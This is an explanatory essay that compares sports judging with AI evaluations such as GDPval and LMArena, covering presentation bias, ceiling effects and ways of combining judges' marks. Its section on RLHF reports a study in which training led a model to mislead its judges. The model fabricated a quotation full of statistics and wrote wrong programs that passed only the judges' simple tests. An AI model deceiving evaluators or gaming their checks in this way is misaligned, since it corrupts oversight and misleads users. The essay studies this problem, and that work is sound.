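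Diving's world federation also warns judges against difficulty bias, and McGee cites a 1986 study of American divers in which judges penalised hard dives less than expected. Diving's scoring system magnifies this bias because it multiplies the judges' marks by a fixed degree of difficulty. An undeserved half point adds twice as much to the score of a dive rated 3.2 as to one rated 1.6.

Rotthoff thinks people outside sport face the same temptation, such as academics who add unnecessary statistics to a paper to impress a referee. An AI system can add statistics, or thirty citations, in seconds.

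### Plain text, slides and spreadsheets

Some of the GDPval results suggest that appearance may matter in AI evaluations too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the win rates for different kinds of file, which vary enormously. (It is unclear whether these figures include ties.)

| Type of file | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
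| PDF | 46% | – |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint slides | 48% | – |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design probably influenced the judges. If so, a model can score higher with an attractive slide deck even if the content is no better than the expert's, and it loses that advantage in plain text.

An alternative explanation is that the tasks differ. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Experts may also be better at some formats than others. Someone who has written client letters for 14 years may write them very well but make ugly slides, so the AI would face a weaker opponent on slides. There were also few plain-text tasks. PDFs, spreadsheets and "other" formats made up more than 80% of the deliverables, leaving less than a fifth for text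 and slides together.

Comparing the two models with each other removes some of these problems, because both attempted the same tasks. GPT-5 was eight points ahead of Claude on plain text and nine points behind on spreadsheets. This reversal fits the judges' explanations, in which Claude stood out for formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. The reversal can't be due to plain-text tasks being harder for AI in general.

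Some of Claude's lead may still come from spreadsheets that worked better, not just looked better, and judges should reward that. The researchers ran Claude through its ordinary user interface so that it could use a new feature for creating and analysing files.

The instructions that rid GPT-5's PDFs of black squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points are another clue. They covered fonts, special characters and chart size, and told the model to convert every page to an image and check for cut-off or overlapping text. The model went from inspecting its work this way 15% of the time to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

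The five-point gain may overstate or understate the effect of formatting. The instructions also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and matched the request, so part of the gain may have come from better content. But most of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, and fixing those too might have raised the win rate further. Because the experiment tested the removal of ugly mistakes, it doesn't show how much a model gains by making sound work look more impressive than it is.

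The judges considered more than appearance. When Claude, Gemini or Grok lost, the most common reason was a failure to follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, so a focus on appearance can also count against an AI whose content is good.

### Length, confidence and a public ranking

Text alone can also look better than it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or wordy. The evidence on assertiveness comes from *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, 2023). The models it studied are now very old, but models can still easily adopt a confident tone.

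These habits matter for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two chatbots and votes for the better one. Wen and colleagues describe the voters as untrained, anonymous and often quick to decide. Companies nevertheless use the ratings to train and advertise their models.

LMArena's operators have tried to separate style from substance by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns votes into ratings. With one style feature, such as length, the formula becomes

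P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q*_A − *q*_B + *b* × (*x*_A − *x*_B)))

where *q* is a chatbot's quality, *x* is the length of its answer and *b* measures how much voters favour length. Suppose that two chatbots are equally good but A always writes more, and that the extra length adds 0.4 to the sum in the exponent. A then wins 60% of the votes. The adjusted ranking estimates *b* from a large number of votes and takes the 0.4 away, which puts the two chatbots level again. The same method works for headings, lists and bold type.

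This adjustment is useful, but it can overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed. The formula doesn't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for covering the exception, so if complete answers are usually long, the adjustment penalises completeness. It also doesn't correct for false statements that voters believed in short, plain answers.

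*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, criticised the ranking because some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the one that did best. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of five points, the highest of the 27 will be about ten points too high on average, by luck. If the versions differ, the company publishes the one that voters like most, which may be the most accurate or just the most charming.

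### When approval becomes the target

Athletes also adapt to whatever earns marks. McGee set out to find biases in diving scores that could help a diver choose which dives to perform. Rotthoff mentions a view in gymnastics that at least one country deliberately attempts very difficult routines and accepts lower execution marks. Neither involves cheating, but over time the scores may reflect athletes' knowledge of the scoring system as well as their ability.

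AI developers can adapt a model to its judges much more thoroughly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the first model over many rounds to get higher scores from the reward model. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the training does little to remove it and may even encourage it.

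Wen and colleagues mention a model that learned from upvotes on a question-and-answer website and began to write longer but worse answers, which an attentive reader could notice. They wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF can also unintentionally produce errors that human judges miss.

The study used two tasks with answers that can be checked. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. The judges, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, saw the model's work from before and after its training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they were right.

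The model's answers were barely more accurate after the training, but the judges approved of them more often and made more mistakes about them:

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
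| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The 58.5% is remarkable because the judges were choosing between two answers. They would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin.

The judges' comments help explain why. Before the training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might defend answer A for a while and then switch to B, which was easy to catch. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the judge agreed with its answer because of them.

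In programming, the researchers had no large collection of human judgments to train on. They had noticed that judges usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the full set. After the training, the judge approved a wrong program that passed only 27% of the full set, because it passed every test the judge wrote. A wrong program from before the training passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

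Two checks strengthen the conclusion that the training signal caused this. Judges spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate, and people missed its remaining errors far less often.

It is less clear how far the result applies to current models and professional judges. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 15 minutes' reading, but the judges had three minutes, so they had to rely largely on the argument. GDPval's experts had much more time to check the facts.

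But the experiment with Chatbot Arena votes is a warning for any judged comparison. The voters were different people from the judges, and they rated ordinary chatbot answers, not arguments about long passages. Training the model with their votes still made its wrong answers more convincing to the judges. A model can therefore pick up habits that appeal to GDPval's judges even if its developer never trained it on GDPval and doesn't know who the judges are.

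### When presentation is part of the work

For many kinds of work, judges are right to care about presentation. A client can't act on a legal memo she doesn't understand, and a correct budget doesn't help much if nobody can find the total. People read poems mostly for the choice and order of the words. GDPval's judges considered structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness, and Patwardhan and colleagues count this among the test's advantages. If an AI produces clearer slides than a consultant, judges have good reason to prefer its work, even if presentation is its only advantage, because clients pay consultants for clear slides.

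This reply is right about presentation that helps people use the work. It is much weaker when judges treat presentation as evidence of something else, such as accuracy. Good headings make a memo easier to follow, but they don't make it more likely that its precedents are still good law.

The reply can't explain the programming result either, because the judges there were not rewarding clarity. After the training, the wrong programs were less clearly written, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts. This seems to have helped them win approval, because judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on a few simple tests.

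A confident tone is harder to classify as good work or the appearance of it. "The court will not enforce this clause" is easier to read than "the court will probably not enforce this clause", and some clients would prefer it. But if the law is unsettled, the first sentence is wrong. The word "probably" is part of the legal advice, so removing it changes the content as well as the style.

### Scoring the same work in two styles

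Testers can measure how much presentation matters by having judges score every piece of work in two forms, one polished and one plain. For example, if an AI and a lawyer each write a memo, an editor who doesn't know which is which puts both into the same plain layout and then into the same polished one, without changing the arguments, the precedents or words like "probably". Another lawyer checks that the meaning hasn't changed. Different judges then score the plain and polished versions, so that nobody sees the same memo twice.

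Suppose the AI's original memo was polished and the lawyer's was plain, and the average marks out of 100 are as follows:

| | Plain layout | Polished layout |
|---|---|---|
| AI's memo | 60 | 68 |
| Lawyer's memo | 62 | 70 |

In their original forms, the AI's memo scores 68 and the lawyer's scores 62. When both have the same layout, plain or polished, the lawyer's memo scores two points higher. Polish adds eight points to either memo, more than the AI's original six-point lead.

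Judging both versions is better than judging only a plain one, because a tester can report both results. A company that plans to send the AI's memos to clients unedited may care more about the 68 to 62 result. The comparison in the same layout is more useful for finding out whether the AI is better at law. The method works much better for memos and reports than for poems, because no editor can put two poems into the same style without changing the poems themselves.

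We still can't tell from the table whether polish deserves its eight points. To find out, the testers could give each version to people like the eventual clients and ask them what the memo advises and what the main risk is. If readers of the polished version answer eight out of ten questions correctly and readers of the plain version only six, the judges had a good reason to prefer the polished one.

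The testers could also plant the same error, such as an overturned precedent, in both versions and count how many judges miss it. If 20% miss it in the plain memo and 35% miss it in the polished one, polish is making mistakes harder to notice. The same layout could both help clients understand the advice and make judges less likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

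## Can judges recognise a performance better than the best human one?

An AI system could do better work than every human expert and still score no higher than the best of them, either because the scale has no higher mark or because the judges cannot see what makes the work better. Both are ceiling effects, which hide differences among the best performances. The problem with the scale is easier to fix, and it has come up many times in sport.

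### How gymnastics ran out of marks

The international gymnastics federation wrote its first code of points in 1949, with a maximum score of 10. In the early 1950s the top scores at major championships were mostly between 9.4 and 9.6, and by the 1970s they had risen to 9.7 and 9.8. Before the 1976 Olympics, the organisers told the scoreboard supplier that three digits would be enough because nobody would score 10.00. Nadia Comăneci of Romania then scored a 10 on the uneven bars, and the board displayed it as 1.00.

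Perfect scores soon became common. At the 1988 European championships in rhythmic gymnastics, three gymnasts shared the all-around gold with perfect scores, and there were so many ties for first place in the individual events that nobody won a silver medal. The three all-around champions may have been equally good, but their scores would have been the same if one had been much better.

Later codes made a 10 harder to reach. Each routine had a "start value", from which judges deducted points for faults. By the early 2000s, a routine with all the required elements had a start value of 8.8, and bonuses for difficult elements could raise it to 10. This worked until the best gymnasts could all include enough difficulty to earn a start value of 10. In the horizontal bar final at the 2004 Olympics, seven of the ten gymnasts had a start value of 10.0 and finished within 0.112 points of one another.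 Igor Cassina of Italy and Paul Hamm of the United States both scored 9.812, and Cassina won the gold on a tie-break.

Alexei Nemov of Russia let go of the bar and caught it again six times, four of them in a row. When the judges gave him 9.725, the crowd protested for almost fifteen minutes. The judges raised his score to 9.762, but he still finished fifth. He had taken a big step on landing, so the low mark may have been fair. But once a routine was hard enough to be marked out of the maximum of 10.0, making it harder could only create more chances to lose points.

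Another dispute at the same Games came from a mistake in the men's all-around. Judges misidentified one element in the parallel bars routine of South Korea's Yang Tae Young and gave the routine a start value of 9.9 instead of 10.0. According to Sports Illustrated's *The Official Mistake* (2004), Yang finished third, 0.049 points behind Hamm, and the federation suspended three judges but let the result stand because South Korea had protested too late. Yang would have won with the missing tenth if nothing else had changed.

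The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected his appeal and noted that nobody could know who would have won, since the judges might have made other mistakes too. GYMmedia's *CAS Decision* (2004) reports that the federation's president accepted the ruling but called the state of judging "still not acceptable". The limit of 10 helped to keep the leaders' scores so close after six routines each that one misread element was worth a gold medal, though it didn't cause the judges' mistake.

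The 2006 system of separate difficulty and execution scores removed the limit on difficulty. Every element has a value, now from 0.1 for the easiest to 1.0 for the hardest. Under recent rules, the difficulty panel adds the values of the eight most valuable elements in a routine, up to two points for including the required types of element, and bonuses for linking elements. Suppose these come to 3.9, 2.0 and 0.3, for a difficulty score of 6.2. The execution panel starts from 10 and takes off 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for each error and a full point for a fall. If the execution score is 8.4, the gymnast's total is 14.6. A rival who performs the same routine just as cleanly, but with an element worth 0.8 in place of one worth 0.5, scores 14.9. Under the old rules, both routines might have started from 10.0.

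Critics said the new system favoured difficulty over form. At that year's world championships, Vanessa Ferrari of Italy won the women's all-around title despite falling off the beam.

An open-ended scale also requires somebody to decide what a new element is worth. Gymnasts submit original elements before a competition, and a committee sets their value. The committee sometimes gives dangerous elements, such as a beam element named after Simone Biles, a low value to discourage gymnasts from trying them. So although the difficulty score has no maximum, the committee still limits how much a gymnast gains from an element nobody else can do.

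In 2004, international figure skating dropped its scoring scale, which was capped at 6.0, because of the 2002 judging scandal, not because judges lacked high enough marks for the best performances.

### Why judges agree most about the best performances

If a scale is running out of room, judges' marks should bunch together at the top, and they do. In their study of eight sports, Heiniger and Mercier grouped performances by the panel's median mark and calculated how widely the judges' marks spread around it. In seven of the sports, the spread follows a curve of roughly this form, where *c* is the median mark:

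spread = *k*₀ + *k*₁ × *c* − *k*₂ × *c*²

Plotted against the marks, disagreement among judges forms an arch. Judges disagree most about mediocre performances and less and less as the marks approach perfection. In sports where performances often go badly wrong, such as diving and trampoline, they also agree about the very worst ones. Gymnasts rarely score in the bottom half of the scale, so the gymnastics data show little except the falling side of the arch.

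Judges may agree more about very good and very bad performances because there is less to disagree about. A judge who watches a clumsy dive has to notice a dozen faults and decide how serious each one is, and may get any of them wrong. A nearly perfect dive has one or two faults, and a belly flop leaves little to assess. Another possible explanation is that marks near the end of the scale have little room to differ. If the median mark is 9.9 out of 10, at least half of the panel must have given between 9.9 and 10, however much their opinions of the dive differed.

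The gymnastics data favour the first explanation. Judges disagreed steadily less as the routines improved, and the top of the scale can't have forced their marks together, because Heiniger and Mercier report that no mark in their data from 2013 to 2016 was close to 10.

This suggests that the judges are careful, but it doesn't mean they can rank the best gymnasts. A judge who mainly counts faults will give two flawless routines the same mark, even if one is better. Vaulting marks are among the most accurate in gymnastics, but Heiniger and Mercier note that this doesn't make vaulters easier to rank, because many perform the same jumps about equally well.

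How reliably judges rank performers depends on the size of the judges' errors compared with the gap between the performers. Suppose two gymnasts deserve 7.0 and 7.5, and a judge's typical error at that level is 0.3. The judge will put them in the right order about 88% of the time. If two better gymnasts deserve 9.0 and 9.1, and the typical error falls to 0.15, the judge will get the order right only 68% of the time, even though each mark is twice as accurate.

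Dressage, in which riders guide horses through set movements, is the exception. Its judges agree most about average performances and disagree more as the riding gets better. Heiniger and Mercier found this pattern at every level of competition they studied and from every judging position around the arena. They think the simplest explanation is that judges have different ideas of what makes a performance excellent, such as what makes a turn on the spot worth 9.0. In routines set to music, disagreement fell again for a few exceptional performances, but that may only be because marks that average close to the maximum have little room to differ.

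Senior lawyers will probably agree that a legal memo citing an overturned precedent is flawed. If two memos contain no errors but differ in how shrewdly they read the client's position, the lawyers may disagree about which is better, as dressage judges do about performances. The better the memos are, the more the lawyers' decision will depend on such differences. GDPval's judges did agree less about the strongest models, but that could be simply because the work they were comparing was closer in quality.

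### Ratings, checklists and win rates

In many AI evaluations, judges rate work from one to five, a much coarser scale than the one that failed in gymnastics. Suppose a lawyer writes memos of quality 4, and three successive AI models write memos of quality 5, 6 and 7. A judge's impression of any memo varies around its true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and she rounds that impression to the nearest mark on the scale.

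| Work | True quality | Average rating out of 5 | Win rate against the lawyer | Win rate against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 4 | 3.9 | – | – |
| Model A | 5 | 4.6 | 76% | 76% |
| Model B | 6 | 4.9 | 92% | 76% |
| Model C | 7 | 5.0 | 98% | 76% |

Each model is better than the last by the same amount, but the ratings rise by 0.7, then 0.3, then less than 0.1. A reader who saw only the ratings would think progress had almost stopped.

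Checklists, often called rubrics, have a similar limit. If a marking sheet has 20 items, such as "identifies the governing state law", a memo that covers all 20 gets full marks. A memo that also makes a strong argument the sheet's writer never thought of gets the same score, or a lower one if that argument replaces a listed item. Testers could allow bonus points, but someone would then have to decide how many an unexpected argument deserves, just as the gymnastics committee has to assign a value to a new element.

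Win rates from pairwise comparison have a ceiling too. They can't go above 100%, and judges' mistakes may stop them well short of that. Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless list 'No "upper limit"' among the advantages of GDPval, because judges only have to say which piece of work is better. In the table, the win rate against the lawyer also flattens out, though later than the ratings. In 200 comparisons with the lawyer, Model C would lose three or four, and an even better model with a quality of 8 would probably lose one or none. Two careless choices by the judges would be enough to hide that difference.

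Patwardhan and colleagues' answer is to replace the human baseline with stronger and stronger models. The last column of the table shows that this works, since every new model beats the one before it 76% of the time and the measure, like chess ratings, can keep rising without reaching a ceiling.

The drawback is that the comparison no longer includes human work. Testers can still link the results in a chain: the lawyer loses to A, A loses to B, and B loses to C. But the chain is a good guide to how C compares with the lawyer only if judges value the same qualities at every step. If B beat A because it made fewer legal errors, and C beat B because it was more pleasant to read, the two wins don't add up to one large lead in legal skill.

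A new baseline also doesn't help when judges can't tell the two models' memos apart. If C's memos are better than B's in a way the panel can't detect, C will win half the time, and the panel will report that the models are equally good.

### Is judging easier than doing?

There is a good argument that judges don't need to be as skilled as the people they judge, because it is easier to notice mistakes than to avoid making any. A diving coach can see that a diver's knees were bent without being able to perform the dive. Someone who would need an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. By this argument, a panel of good lawyers could recognise that a memo is better than any they could write themselves.

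Gymnastics supports a modest version of the argument, in which judging may be easier than performing but still takes expertise in the same activity. Nearly all international judges are former gymnasts, according to Heiniger and Mercier, but they needn't have been champions, and they could no longer perform the routines they mark. They do need a lot of training. Studies that Heiniger and Mercier cite found that novice judges look down at their scoring sheets more often and miss errors as a result. Experienced judges anticipate movements better and catch errors at the edge of their vision, and those who were gymnasts draw on the physical memory of doing the moves.

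The argument is weaker when errors are subtle, because a judge has to find an error before she can recognise it. The officials who misread Yang's routine were experts whose only job was to identify elements. In the experiment on training with human feedback, the hurried judges missed most of the trained model's wrong answers. A senior lawyer reading a memo also has to look elsewhere to find the ruling that overturned a precedent, whereas everything needed to check a sudoku is on the page.

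Judges can also fail to recognise a better performance when it uses a method they don't know. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines testing chess programs in 1970. Grandmasters could choose the best move in a set of positions, and testers could count how often a program chose the same move. For decades this would have ranked programs correctly, because a program that disagreed with a grandmaster was nearly always wrong. By the late 1990s, some of the moves marked as mistakes would have been better than the grandmasters' choices, and ten years later the scores would have been meaningless.

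Suppose a chess program is scored by how often it chooses the same move as grandmasters, who pick the best move in 85 positions out of 100. A program that always finds the best move would score 85%. A weaker program that imitates grandmasters, including their errors, might score 95%, and its score would fall if it learned to play perfectly.

Chess didn't have this problem in practice because programs can play one another. Manheim adds that a grandmaster who kept losing to a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better than him. Games between programs could show the difference, and Manheim says they showed that chess programs took about ten years after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best people. Similarly, a panel of judges may be right that an AI's memo is better than the best lawyer's but have little idea how much better.

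Better performance is also hard to recognise when the results take years to appear. Manheim imagines an AI that sees a cancer on a scan where no doctor can. Doctors supply the test's answer key, so the AI loses a mark. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, somebody could correct the key, but he doubts that anyone would bother. The problem is worse for treatment, because if an AI recommends a drug that doctors think is unsafe for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

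Manheim concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields without people being able to tell. This seems too pessimistic where somebody is willing to wait for results or run a trial, as medicine regularly does with treatments that many doctors doubt. His argument is much stronger against tests that rely only on experts' immediate opinions. Experts may also miss something unaided but see it once somebody points it out. For example, a grandmaster who dismisses a program's move may change his mind after watching the next ten moves.

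### Proving a machine better than its judges

Fallible people can sometimes prove that a machine is more accurate than they are, even if nobody knows the right answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show how for tasks in which each item has one correct label, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Their method calculates an upper limit for the people's accuracy and a lower limit for the machine's. If the machine's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the machine is more accurate.

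The limit on people comes from how often they agree. Suppose two annotators (people who label the items) are right on shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ of the items. Whenever both are right, they agree. If one person being right makes the other at least as likely to be right as usual, then both are right on at least *a*₁ × *a*₂ of the items, and

agreement ≥ *a*₁ × *a*₂

For two equally accurate people, this means that

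accuracy ≤ √agreement

If two judges agree on 81% of the items, neither can be right more than 90% of the time. Both could easily be less accurate, since they may also agree on wrong answers.

The limit on the machine comes from comparing it with a reference label, such as the majority vote of several annotators. The reference can be wrong too, so

agreement with reference = both right + both wrong in the same way

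machine's accuracy = both right + machine right where the reference is wrong

The first terms are the same, so the machine's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference if, on the items where the reference is wrong, the machine gives the right label at least as often as it repeats the reference's mistake.

Xu and colleagues applied this to a well-known language test with 10,000 items. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled every item. Pairs of annotators chose the same label about 77% of the time, which puts an upper limit of √0.77, or about 88%, on the average annotator's accuracy. A more cautious calculation, which allows for the small number of annotators, gives a limit of 90.4%. The best model they checked, now very old, matched the reference labels 91.9%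 of the time. If the two assumptions hold, it was more accurate than the average annotator, and the sample was large enough to make a lucky result very unlikely.

The method can also be inconclusive. In sorting film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive, the best model matched the reference 59.1% of the time, while the upper limit for people was 66% or 79%, depending on the version. The model could have been better or worse than the annotators.

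To check their assumptions on tasks with known answers, Xu and colleagues generated pictures with 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers which colour or which shape was the most common. Both assumptions held, and the true accuracies fell on the correct side of the limits. The workers also did surprisingly badly, picking the right colour out of three 84% of the time and the right shape out of five only 54%.

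The assumption about the machine is easy to accept for counting shapes, because nothing makes a counting program repeat human errors. A model trained on people's labels might learn their mistakes. Suppose the reference labels are wrong on 10 items out of 100, and the model matches the reference on 92, including 7 of the wrong ones. The model is then right on 85 of the items where it matches the reference and on at most 3 of the others, so its accuracy is at most 88%, below the supposed lower limit of 92%. Mistakes that annotators share also raise their agreement with one another, which gives the calculation some protection by raising the limit that the model has to beat. Xu and colleagues still advise collecting a small set of items with known answers wherever possible.

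Even when the method works, it shows only that the machine beat the *average* annotator, who may be an online worker in a hurry. If the reference labels are 93% accurate, even a perfect machine will score only 93%. The method also requires items with one correct label, so it could test yes-or-no predictions about whether courts will enforce non-compete clauses, but not the quality of the memos explaining those predictions.

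### Checking the objection instead of the answer

A reader who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether line 12 on page 31 follows from line 11. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test on this difference, called critique-resilient benchmarking, in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*. AI models search for errors in one another's answers, and people rule only on the specific objections that the models can't settle. An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds.

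The test works as a contest between two models, here in mathematics:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. If the other model finds a real error in that answer, or shows that the question makes no sense, the question is thrown out.
2. The second model answers the question. It loses if it can't.
3. The first model either accepts the answer or objects to something specific, such as a missing case or a failed step.
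4. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the models not involved in the contest vote on it.
5. If the vote isn't unanimous, the objection goes to a person with a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics or computer science. That person reads the objection and the debate, and doesn't have to certify the whole answer.

Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models of very different strengths and 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 2,464 pairs of questions and answers. After they dropped the invalid questions, 1,897 contests remained, and the answering model won 1,226. People had to rule on only 61 objections, including some to the questioners' own answers. The resulting ranking correlated well with the models' results in three mathematics competitions (between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means the same order).

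They also wanted to know whether the method would still work if the models were far more capable than the people judging them. They couldn't test that directly, so they replaced the human judges with weak models. GPT-3.5, by far the worst of the eight at answering the questions, reached the same verdict as people on 93% of the 61 objections. This is good evidence that judging an objection is easier than solving the problem, although 61 cases is a small number. The final rankings also hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence because the objections that went to people affected only about 3% of the contests, so almost any judge would have produced similar rankings.

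The larger weakness is that an answer can survive because nobody noticed what was wrong with it. Of the 1,819 answers that models gave to valid questions, the questioner accepted 1,201 without objecting. The four strongest models won between 84% and 100% of the contests on one another's questions. They may have been right that often, or they may have missed the same kinds of error, and the method provides no way to tell which. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives today's critics may be refuted by better ones later. The method also has a ceiling of its own, because scores that close to 100% leave little room to show which of the four models is best.

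For judges of professional work, the method would help most with subtle errors. If a rival AI had pointed out the overturned precedent in memo A, the three senior lawyers could have confirmed it in five minutes. It would help less with an unfamiliar approach, because an argument that survives every objection has no known flaw but may still be no better than the usual one. Some objections also can't be settled by looking at one passage. A lawyer can check whether a case was overturned in March, but can't check in the same way whether a judge in this county will dislike the argument, which may matter more to the client. Marro and colleagues limit their claims to fields in which a wrong answer contains an error that somebody can point to and check, and they doubt that creative writing or policy analysis qualifies.

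## What does combining many judges correct, and what does it leave?

The main reason for using a panel is that one judge may catch what another misses, such as a flaw in a legal memo. Combining marks reduces error when judges make different mistakes, because marks that are too high and too low partly cancel out. A mistake that the whole panel makes stays in the result however many judges there are. The result also depends on how the organisers combine the marks, especially if a judge is marking dishonestly.

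### Three ways to combine five marks

Suppose five judges give a skier's run 86, 86, 87, 87 and 95 out of 100. The mean is 88.2, which is higher than four of the five marks. The trimmed mean, which leaves out one 86 and the 95, is 86.7. The median, the middle mark when all five are in order, is 87.

| Marks | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86, 86, 87, 87, 95 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 87 |
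| Top mark rises to 100 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 87 |
| Every mark rises by 2 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 89 |

Changing the 95 to 100 raises the mean by one point and leaves the other two results unchanged. But if every judge is 2 points more generous, all three results rise by 2, and no one can detect the shared bias from the marks alone.

Extra points that go to every skier in a contest don't change the ranking. But when judges compare an AI with a lawyer, the extra points may go to only one side. If the whole panel adds 2 points for a polished layout and only the AI's memos have one, the AI gains 2 points under any of the three methods.

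If judges' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of five marks has an error variance about 43% larger than the mean's, and the trimmed mean's is about 14% larger. The mean is therefore the best choice when every judge is honest and competent, while the median and trimmed mean protect against extreme marks from a bad judge.

### Why extra judges stop helping

Judges on the same panel tend to make related errors. Gymnastics judges learn the same code, and three lawyers may all have trained before a recent change in the law.

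Let *s*² be the variance of one judge's error, *r* the correlation between two judges' errors, and *n* the number of judges. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the panel's mean error = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows. With *s*² = 1, the results are:

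| Judges | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Related errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

When *r* is 0.3, no number of judges gets the variance below 0.3, which is only slightly better than three independent judges would manage.

The formula covers errors that vary from one performance to the next. A constant bias comes on top:

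average squared error = bias² + variance

If the judges share a bias of 2 points, expanding the panel from three to nine lowers the average squared error only from 4.53 to 4.38, which hardly justifies paying six more judges.

Combining votes has the same limit as combining marks. Suppose each judge picks the better of two memos 82% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three judges is right 91% of the time and a majority of nine is right 99% of the time. Now suppose one comparison in ten contains a persuasive error that fools every judge, and each judge is still right 82% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 88% of the time, and even a very large panel can't be right more than 90% of the time.

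### What happened when freestyle skiing dropped the extreme marks

In the freeski halfpipe, athletes perform tricks on the walls of a long channel of snow, and each judge gives the run a single mark out of 100. Until 2018, the international ski federation averaged the marks of five judges. From the 2018/19 season it used six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest marks.

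Dropping a biased mark weakens its effect on the result. Krumer and colleagues examined whether dropping marks also makes judges less biased. They collected 29,383 marks, including those the federation later dropped, for 5,305 runs at World Cups, world championships and Olympics between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons.

Theory doesn't settle what a biased judge will do. Suppose five judges give 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88, and the sixth thinks her compatriot's run deserves 86. If she gives 86, the trimmed mean is 86. If she gives 95, the federation drops it, but the 88 now counts and the result rises to 86.5. That is a gain of half a point, compared with 1.5 points if all six marks counted. So she still has a reason to exaggerate, though a weaker one. She also has a reason not to, because everyone can see in the official results which marks the federation dropped, and a judge whose marks are often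 among them may look biased or incompetent.

The study compared the marks that different judges gave the same run and adjusted for how generously each judge scored that season, so the athlete's ability and any home advantage can't distort the result.

| Runs | Extra points for compatriots, before | After | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 (0.168) |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (0.220) |
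| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (0.495) |

The favouritism was clear before the change. Across all runs, it equalled about a sixth of the usual spread of marks for a single run, and in men's finals it equalled 29% of that spread. After the change, it was statistically insignificant overall and in all ten subgroups the researchers examined.

The order of the marks shows a similar pattern. On a panel of five, an unbiased judge should give the highest mark 20% of the time, but judges did so for about 28% of their compatriots' runs. On the later panels of six, where the unbiased figure is 16.7%, the shares were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women. The women's figure is still significantly above the unbiased one.

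The estimate's change from significant to insignificant is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fall of 0.240 (standard error 0.168) could be due to chance. The fall was significant at the 5% level in only one of the ten subgroups, men's finals. In women's finals, the estimate barely changed.

The federation also enlarged the panel when it introduced trimming, and the larger panel alone could shrink the measured bias. If the new sixth judge always agreed with the compatriot judge, the gap between the compatriot and the other judges would narrow by a fifth. Krumer and colleagues point out that this is the most the extra judge could narrow the gap if nobody else's marks changed, and that the estimated fall was 66%.

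Other changes are harder to rule out. Since about the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert has warned the head judge about unusually large gaps between marks, although the spread of marks did not narrow. Only 12 of the 55 judges in the data worked both before and after trimming began. The calculation allows for newcomers being more or less generous, but they may also have been less nationalistic. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always dropped the extreme marks, would be a useful comparison. If favouritism fell there too, trimming was probably not the cause.

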